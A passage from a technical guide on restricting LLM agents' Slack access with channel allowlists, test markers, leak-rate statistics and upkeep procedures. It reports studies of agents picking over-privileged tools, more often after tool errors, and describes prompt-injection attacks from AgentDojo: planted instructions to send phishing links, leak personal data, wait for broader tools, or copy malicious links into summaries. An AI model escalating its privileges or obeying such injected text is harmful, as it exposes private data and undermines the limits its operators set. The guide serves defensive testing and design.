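If the agent replies that it has no access to *test-joined*, that is evidence that the limit works only if the filter refused the call. The agent may instead have made no call, given up after a temporary error, or read the marker and left it out of the reply.

In an October 2026 experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues gave agents three narrow tools that each failed on the first call and three broader ones that always worked. In most scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried each narrow tool once and then stopped, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the broader tools. Nothing would have blocked it from using them, so the restraint came from the model, and another model with the same tools might not have shown it.

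The tester should therefore look for the marker in everything the program passes to the model, as well as in the reply. If the agent uses Slack's Real-time Search API, whose terms forbid storing results, the test program can search the results in memory and record only whether the marker appeared.

The filter's log should contain an entry for each attempt. If an agent trial leaves no entry for *test-joined*, the agent never tried to read it through the filter, so the trial did not test the filter. If the marker reached the model without a log entry, it bypassed the filter, perhaps through a second Slack connection.

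Slack also recommends logging who triggered each request, which model handled it, the tools called, the number of retries and the type of error. Retry counts and error types help the tester tell a refusal from an outage. Slack's Audit Logs API covers administrative changes, so during the tests it should show the changes the tester made to the app and its configuration, and no others. To track individual reads, the company has to rely mainly on its own log.

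### What a clean result means

If the agent leaks nothing in 60 trials, the true leak rate could still be about 5%. With a true rate of *p* and independent trials, the chance of 60 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest rate that would still produce such a run one time in twenty is found as follows:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a feature that runs 200 times a week, like triage, would leak in almost ten of those runs if they resembled the trials. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

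| Clean trials in a row | Highest leak rate they leave plausible |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Sending the same prompt 60 times to a model with little randomness is closer to a single trial, so the tester should vary the task, the wording and the place of any planted instruction. The calculation should also count only the trials that exercised the filter. If the log shows that the agent tried to read *test-joined* in only 12 of the 60, the filter has passed 12 tests, and a failure rate of up to 22% is still plausible.

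Repeating a direct call to the filter adds little, because the filter is ordinary code and returns the same result for the same input. The tester learns more by trying another form of the channel's name or another route.

Tests need to include permitted reads too, because a filter that refuses everything would pass every leak test. If the filter wrongly refuses 3 of 60 permitted reads, the estimated rate of wrong refusals is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 14%. This interval uses the Wilson method, which Parkinson and colleagues chose because it stays reliable with small samples and extreme rates. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) measure a similar problem in a system that hides tools until the agent has permission to use them. They count the tasks that fail because a tool the agent needed, and could have been authorised to use, never became available.

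### Agents often choose more access than they need

The fifth step, the temporary error, comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents choose tools. Its 544-scenario test produced the earlier figure that 6 of 11 agents chose excessive privilege more than 30% of the time. Each scenario offers three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which can complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. An agent fails a scenario if it uses a higher-privilege tool within five turns while it still has an untried lower-privilege one.

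The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The closest scenarios to reading too many channels were the 99 in which the broader tool exposed more data than necessary. Failure rates in those ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B. The study involved no attacker and did not limit tools, arguments or data. It measured only what the agents chose when everything was open to them.

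Tool errors made models more likely to use higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in another 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 more after trying two. When Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios, they also tested three small models with no tool errors. Two of them, both Qwen models, used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% and 87.7% when the lower-privilege tools failed first.

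Neither study tested refusals from a filter, which aren't temporary errors. But an agent could react to a refusal much as it would to a temporary error, so the refusal message should make clear that retrying won't help, and the agent shouldn't have access to a broader tool.

*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, suggests why an agent might choose Slack's search. It found that models tend to choose tools with fewer required arguments, even when they have the information to fill in more. When a request involves several targets, they also tend to choose a tool that covers everything instead of using a narrow tool several times. An agent that has to check 12 channels might well search the whole workspace once instead of making 12 history calls.

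Better prompts help, but they don't replace enforcement. Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its privilege level and told the agents to prefer the lowest-privilege tool that could do the task. On Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios completed without any broader tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, so almost half still did not meet that standard. Labels alone mostly delayed the move to a broader tool. With both the labels and the instruction, GPT-5.2 never chose a broader tool prematurely in 544 scenarios, though the reported interval for that rate was 0 to 1%.

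Results also depend heavily on the setup. Llama-3.1-8B failed in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun. A company that changes its model, or even how it runs it, should repeat its agent trials.

### The Slack tasks in AgentDojo

Most experiments on limiting agents under attack use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for prompt injection that simulates Slack, banking, travel and office work. Its Slack environment has 11 tools, 21 user tasks and 5 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal gives 105 attack cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to Slack and find her email address on her website. The attacker plants instructions in web pages, with goals such as sending a phishing link to a colleague.

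These attacks succeeded in 92% of Slack cases against GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The researchers suggest the rate was high because the attacker controlled a large share of the text the tools returned. That supports limiting how much the agent can read, although they did not test an agent that could read less.

They did test limiting the agent's tools. Before seeing any untrusted text, the model picked the tools it would need and lost access to the rest, which lowered attack success across all four environments to 7.5%. This worked well when the user's task only required reading and the attacker's goal required writing. It couldn't help when the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of cases, or when the agent couldn't choose its tools in advance.

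Planning calls in advance is especially hard in the Slack environment. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 18 of the 21 tasks as leaving the details of a call open and the other three as leaving the action itself open. In the invitation task, for example, the email address must come from a web page the attacker may control. A standing feature with a fixed channel list avoids part of this difficulty.

### Later systems that limit privileges

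Later systems check how an agent uses its tools as well as which tools it has. *Progent* (2025) applies rules to the name and arguments of each tool call. A language model writes the rules for the task, but ordinary code enforces them. *Progent* found that filtering by tool alone was too coarse, since it either blocks a tool the task needs or permits every use of it. A channel ID is an argument, so a channel allowlist is the kind of rule *Progent* enforces.

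Other designs track where information comes from and where it goes. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives untrusted text to a separate agent with fewer privileges. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels tools and data sources and blocks forbidden paths between them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits what agents can do with permissions they pass to one another, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts a gateway with a strict allowlist between the agent and its tools.

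The table gives their results on AgentDojo, except where it names another benchmark.

| System | What it limits | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Progent* | Tools and arguments | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | About the same |
| Kim and colleagues | Flow of untrusted data | 0% with it | Tasks completed securely rose from 27.84% to 55.67% |
| Ji and colleagues | Data flow between tools | 0% with it | About the same, on a separate benchmark |
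| *Bounded Agents* | Tool calls under delegated permissions | 0% with it | Under attack, 58.8% in banking and 86.7% in office work |
| *aiAuthZ* (banking only) | Tool calls and arguments | 0% with or without it | Fell from 100% to 80% without an attack |

The zeros should be read as cautiously as a clean marker test. *Bounded Agents* includes the 105 Slack cases in its evaluation. Zero successes in 105 independent cases would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.8%, and these cases aren't independent, because they reuse 21 tasks and 5 goals. According to the paper, an injected call also sometimes runs without counting as a success, for instance because the data the attacker wanted wasn't in the agent's context yet. The company should likewise record attempts in its own tests, even when nothing leaks.

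*aiAuthZ* shows why attempted calls matter even when the attack fails. Both 2026 models it tested resisted the attack without a defence, so the gateway couldn't lower the attack's success rate. But the models made seven calls that served the attacker, and the gateway blocked them. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which accounts for the whole fall in completed tasks. With only 20 cases per condition, neither result gives a precise rate, but one wrong refusal can clearly matter a lot when a feature has few kinds of task.

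Averages across environments can hide a drop in performance on the Slack tasks. *DRIFT* (2025) generates rules for an agent's tool calls and is meant to isolate injected text. With GPT-4o and no attack, it lowered completion of the Slack tasks from 81.0% to 71.4%, or from 17 of the 21 tasks to 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also completed two fewer tasks, while two smaller models completed no fewer. Across all four environments, GPT-4o did slightly better with *DRIFT* than without it.

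None of these experiments tests a limit on which channels an agent may read on its own, separately from other limits. Such a limit wouldn't stop AgentDojo's phishing example, where the instruction arrives in a web page and the harm comes from sending a message. Iyer and Babu's proposed system wouldn't limit channels, because it treats read-only tools as low-risk and lets the agent use them without authorisation. The nearest design is *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which attaches permissions to individual resources, much as a file system does, instead of to whole tools.

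The experiments are therefore good evidence that checks outside the model can stop many harmful calls, but only indirect evidence for channel allowlists. A direct test would put secrets in the unlisted channels and run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the allowlist. The marker test is a small version of this.

### What remains possible under a correct allowlist

Even if every marker test passes, a customer's message in a listed support channel could still tell the triage agent to collect account details from earlier requests, all of which it is allowed to read. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) studies this kind of attack in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the injected text targets personal data the agent sees during its task.

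An injection can also do harm without any forbidden call. For example, a message could cause the incident agent to blame the wrong supplier, even though the agent reads only listed channels and posts its summary in the usual place. *Progent* treats attacks that change only the agent's text as out of scope. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe injected text that tells the agent to wait for a later task that comes with the tools the attack needs. Starting each run with an empty context prevents this, unless the feature saves notes between runs.

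Content from listed channels can also reach the wrong people. To test for this, the company can put one of the same markers in each listed channel, run the feature and check every place it posts. If a marker from a private support channel appears where someone outside that channel can read it, the feature has failed the viewer rule, even though the filter worked.

The last danger is that an agent that can post, send direct messages or invite people can spread a phishing link using only text from listed channels. Kim and colleagues point out that this doesn't require a hidden instruction. If a user asks for a summary by email and one of the sources contains a malicious link, the agent may copy the link into the email as part of the summary. The digest's webhook limits the damage to one channel, but people there may trust a link more because the company's own digest posted it. The program should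 therefore remove links from the agent's output or allow only links to approved sites.

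## Run the setup: upkeep, costs and when to merge apps

After a feature passes its tests, someone has to keep its allowlist, its bot's channel membership and its scopes consistent, because colleagues will invite the bot to new channels, teams will archive old ones, and developers will ask for more scopes.

### Who requests, approves and records a change

| Change | Who requests it | Who approves it | Where the record is |
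|---|---|---|---|
| Add a public channel | Anyone who uses the feature | The feature's owner | Allowlist file |
| Add a private channel | Anyone in the channel | The feature's owner and the people who run the channel | Allowlist file |
| Add a scope | The developer | The feature's owner, then a Slack administrator | App manifest and Slack's approval request |
| Replace a token | The developer, on a schedule | Nobody, if the scopes stay the same | Secrets manager |
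| Retire the feature | The feature's owner | A Slack administrator | Allowlist file and app manifest |

The app manifest is a file that describes an app's settings, including its scopes.

Slack's approval process can handle the requests for scopes. Salesforce, which owns Slack, suggests making members add a comment to each request and sending all notices to one channel. It also suggests restricting members to apps from Slack's public marketplace. But according to Slack's *Manage app settings and permissions*, that restriction doesn't stop members from creating and installing internal apps. So a company that uses this restriction still needs to require approval, or a member could set up a fourth app that nobody reviews.

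An invitation to a channel doesn't go through this process, so the company needs its own record of channels. A text file for each feature, in a code repository, is enough:

```
feature: incident-summaries
owner: engineering
channels:
  - id: C12345678
    name: inc-payments
    type: public
    reason: payment outages start here
    approved: 2026-10-12, J. Okafor
  - id: C23456789
    name: db-migration
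    type: public
    reason: database move in progress
    approved: 2026-10-20, J. Okafor
    expires: 2026-11-20
```

The filter uses the ID and the expiry date, and blocks the channel after that date. The reason and the approver's name help whoever reviews the entry six months later decide whether to keep it.

To add a channel, someone proposes an allowlist entry, the owner approves it, and a member invites the bot. The last two steps can happen in either order, because the feature can't read the channel until both are done. The developer then reads one message through the filter to confirm that it works. To remove a channel, the company deletes the entry and removes the bot. In an emergency it should remove the bot first, since that takes one command and no approval.

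### Compare the list with actual membership

A script can compare the allowlist with the bot's membership and the filter's log every week.

| What the script finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The bot is in an unlisted channel | Remove the bot |
| The bot is missing from a listed channel | Invite it, or delete the entry |
| The feature hasn't read a listed channel all quarter | Ask the owner whether to delete the entry |
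| A public channel is now private or shared | Block reads until the owner decides |
| A channel has a new name | Update the name, and ask whether the channel's purpose has changed |
| A channel is archived | Delete the entry, unless the feature needs the old messages |

An allowlist entry for an archived channel does little harm unless someone reopens the channel for another purpose, because the old approval would then apply again. The program that adds new incident channels to the list can prevent this by giving each entry an expiry date.

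The audit app can't see triage's private channels, but the filter's log provides a partial check. If the filter drops an incoming message from an unlisted channel, someone has invited the bot there. This check misses channels where nobody is posting.

Scopes need a separate comparison. In 2026, Slack added `slack manifest diff`, a command that prints the differences between the manifest in the repository and the app's live settings. The developer should run it before `slack manifest sync`, which synchronises the two, to avoid accepting a change that nobody approved. Kemple also suggests using scripts to check the scopes of every app in the workspace, which would reveal apps that aren't in the repository.

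Only the Enterprise+ plan includes audit logs, according to Slack's pricing page. On cheaper plans, the repository's history will be the main record of who changed what.

Once a quarter, the owner should review the whole list and the app's scopes, because the script can find a channel that nobody reads but can't detect when a channel has become too sensitive for the feature.

### Replace tokens and retire features

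Without token rotation, a Slack token never expires, so someone has to replace it on a schedule. According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, revoking such a token usually cancels the app's authorisation, so someone has to reinstall the app. The developer should replace the token when the feature is idle, then store the new one, check that the bot is still in its channels and repeat the direct tests.

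With rotation on, the program gets a new token every 12 hours, and revoking one token leaves the installation in place. Bolt, Slack's framework for building apps, handles the exchange automatically. But each refresh token works only once, so a program that fails to save the new one will soon lose access. Slack also advises refreshing a token before it expires. The weekly digest therefore needs at least 14 refreshes between runs, and a failed refresh on Tuesday might go unnoticed until the digest is due. A company can't turn rotation off once it's on, so it should try rotation on a test app first.

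To retire a feature, the company stops the feature's triggers and uninstalls its app, which revokes all of the app's tokens. It then deletes the feature's credential for the filter, stored secrets and allowlist. If the company only stops the program, the token keeps working and the bot stays in its channels.

### Clear the copies that remain

Removing a channel from the allowlist stops new reads, but the feature may already have copied messages elsewhere.

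| Where a copy may remain | How to clear it |
|---|---|
| The agent's memory | Delete notes from that channel, or all notes if they don't record their source |
| Stored thread summaries | Delete them by channel ID |
| A search index | Delete the channel's entries, including any stored text |
| Session transcripts | Use the filter's log to find the runs that read the channel, then delete their transcripts |
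| Program logs | Delete any message text, and keep the IDs and decisions |
| Posts in Slack | Ask the owner which summaries to delete |
| Backups | Find out when they expire |

Stored summaries are easy to forget. Kemple recommends keeping a running summary under the thread's timestamp to avoid fetching a long thread for every new message. A timestamp doesn't identify the channel, so the program should store the channel's ID with it. Otherwise, summaries from a channel the feature can no longer read are hard to find.

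The company should stop the reads before it clears anything, or the feature may copy the messages again. The company can then search each store for an unusual phrase from the removed channel, as in the marker tests.

A company that uses Claude Tag has less control, because Anthropic stores the transcripts and memory. Deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from a transcript that already includes it. Archiving a channel deletes nothing, and neither does turning Claude Tag off. Several controls do delete data:

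- If the menu on a channel's page offers "Remove this scope", selecting it deletes the data recorded for that channel so far.
- An Owner can delete individual memory files. Public channels share a memory, so notes from a public channel will probably be under the workspace.
- On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can have sessions deleted after a set period of inactivity, with a minimum of 30 days. This leaves memory in place, and the Owner can't exempt a channel.
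- Disconnecting the workspace deletes all of its data.

No setting deletes a single thread's transcript, so the company has to contact Anthropic to have one deleted. A search can also copy one channel's messages into another channel's transcript. Deleting the first channel's data may well leave that copy in place, so the company should ask Anthropic about it if the messages were sensitive.

Copies can remain in backups for a limited time after any of these deletions. If the company runs sessions on its own machines, it has to delete the files there itself. Anthropic's audit log records the removal of a channel's scope but not deletions under the inactivity setting, so the company should note when it turned that setting on.

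### What separate apps cost to run

Three apps need three approvals and three sets of secrets. Slack lets administrators approve low-risk scopes automatically, but all three apps need a history scope, which calls for manual review. A standard template can shorten that review by giving every app the same layout and secret handling. But someone has to maintain the template, and a mistake in it will appear in every app created from it.

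Several bots can also confuse people. In the example, people need to mention only one, because triage starts when a request arrives and the digest runs on a schedule. A company with eight bots that people call by name could add a front-desk bot that tells them which one to use, but this would be one more app to maintain. The front-desk bot should only give directions, and never collect the other bots' answers.

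Separate programs can duplicate code, which makes every platform change more work. For instance, Slack plans to deprecate its older Assistant messaging experience in February 2027, and developers will have to update every agent that uses it. A shared code base with separate credentials avoids most of the repetition. But a fault in the shared filter can affect all three features, so the company should release changes to one feature first. Incident summaries are a good choice because they read only public channels and run 30 times a week, so problems should appear quickly. The digest's channels are public too, but it might take a week to reveal a fault.

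A narrow list will sometimes leave out something useful. During an outage, the explanation may be in a database team's channel that isn't on the list. The owner can add the channel with an expiry date a few days away, as in the file above. This takes someone's time during an incident, and any copies the feature makes will remain after that date. If people keep requesting the same channel, it probably belongs on the permanent list.

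Silent failure is worse, because nobody knows to ask for the missing channel. Engineers who worked on an incident will probably notice a gap in its summary. But people read the digest to find out what they missed, so they can't tell when one of its 12 channels is missing. Slack advises against letting an agent fail silently and recommends fixed messages for errors. The digest could end with a line such as "Read 11 of 12 channels. Could not read #product-news." The program should write this line itself, because a model might leave it out or guess at the reason.

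This line adds a little clutter, and it can reveal a channel's name. It should name only listed channels that every reader can open. For private channels, it can give only the count, and the owner can receive the name separately.

The log should also distinguish a refusal by the filter from an error in Slack. For about three hours on September 26, 2025, a bug made internal apps return a *rate_limited* error when they read channels or threads, according to Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025). An owner who saw only "channel unavailable" might have wasted time checking the allowlist, or widened the app's access even though permissions weren't the problem.

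### Slack's rate limits and app caps

Slack limits how often an app can call each method. According to Slack's *Rate limits*, the limits apply per method, per workspace and per app, so using three separate apps gives each one its own allowance. Adding tokens to an app doesn't increase its allowance, because all of its tokens in a workspace share it (Slack, 2018).

Internal apps can make at least 50 calls a minute to read channel histories, and at least 50 more to read threads. If incident summaries and support triage share an app, a summary that has to read 80 threads could use up the thread allowance, and a support request that arrived at that moment would have to wait. A separate app for triage avoids this delay because it has its own allowance.

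Splitting features into separate apps doesn't raise every rate limit. An app can generally post one message a second in a channel, but Slack also limits posting across the whole workspace. Slack allows most teams 10 or more search calls a minute and larger teams up to 400 or more, with an additional limit for each user. A general assistant that makes nine search calls to answer one question could use most of a small team's allowance for that minute. Slack applies the same limits to the tools in the official MCP server.

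A feature bought from a vendor can read channels more slowly than one built in-house. Slack (2025) cut the limit for reading channel histories to one call a minute for commercial apps that it hasn't approved for its marketplace, but exempted internal apps. At the lower limit, reading the digest's 12 channels would take at least 11 minutes, even with only one call per channel.

The number of apps matters mainly on the free plan. Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces* gives a cap of 10 third-party or custom apps, so the three features would use three of the 10. Slack's pricing page gives the same cap and lists unlimited apps on every paid plan. Slack's *Application Integration* lists different caps: three apps on the free plan, 10 on Pro and no cap on Business+. The pricing and help pages are consistent with each other and probably right, but a company on Pro should confirm this before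 planning more than 10 apps.

### When to merge two apps

The invented workspace gives a rough idea of how much extra upkeep separate apps need. The three apps have 22 channel entries in total, compared with 20 on a single list. At two minutes an entry, a quarterly review takes 44 minutes for three lists and 40 for one. Replacing each token every quarter means 12 replacements a year with three apps and 4 with one.

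To compare the totals, we can assume that replacing a token takes 15 minutes and reviewing a scope takes two minutes, the same as reviewing a channel. The three apps have eight scopes between them, and a single app would need six.

yearly upkeep = 4 × (2 × channel entries + 2 × scopes + 15 × apps)

The company can merge two apps and still keep a separate allowlist for each feature in the filter. The table includes this option. Weekly exposure is measured as before, assuming the filter works.

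| Design (invented example) | Upkeep a year | Weekly exposure | The most one stolen token can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three apps, three lists | 7 h | 992 | 12 public or 4 private channels |
| Two apps (triage separate), three lists | 5 h 52 min | 992 | 16 public or 4 private channels |
| One app, three lists | 4 h 44 min | 992 | All 20 channels |
| One app, one list | 4 h 28 min | 4,620 | All 20 channels |

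Merging the lists saves 16 minutes a year but makes weekly exposure nearly five times as high, so even a company that wants only one app should keep three lists.

Merging the apps saves more: 68 minutes a year for each app removed. Replacing tokens accounts for an hour of that, so with token rotation the saving falls to 8 minutes, plus whatever time the company spends keeping rotation working. The weekly exposure figure doesn't change, because it doesn't count token theft or filter failures. In either case, a single app could expose the four support channels along with everything else. For triage, avoiding that risk is well worth 68 minutes a year.

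These figures leave out the initial setup and any time people lose when a channel is missing. They also depend on the guesses of two and 15 minutes, but doubling both would only raise the upkeep of an extra app to about two and a quarter hours a year.

Separate apps take a lot of extra upkeep when many features read the same channels. Suppose one team has ten features that all read the same 30 public channels. With ten apps and ten lists, channel reviews would take 40 hours a year and token replacement another 10. One app with one list would take 5 hours a year in total. A stolen token would expose the same 30 channels either way, so the extra 45 hours would add almost no protection.

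Two apps are worth merging if their features match in sensitivity, audience and owner and read mostly the same channels, provided that:

- neither feature would gain a scope that lets it read a new kind of conversation;
- the company could accept both features stopping if it had to revoke their shared token.

The company should keep incident summaries and the digest in separate apps unless one person takes over both, because they have different owners and share only two channels. They do have the same reading scope, and the company could probably accept both stopping at once. Even with one owner, though, merging them would put the digest in an app that can post in every channel its bot has joined, whereas the digest's webhook can post in only one. The filter would then have to block the digest from using the posting tool.

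To merge two apps, the developer picks one to keep, invites its bot to the other's channels and adds only the scopes it still needs. Both features then run through the filter, each with its own allowlist. After repeating the tests, the company uninstalls the other app. The company should split the features into separate apps again if one later needs a private channel or a reading scope that the other doesn't.
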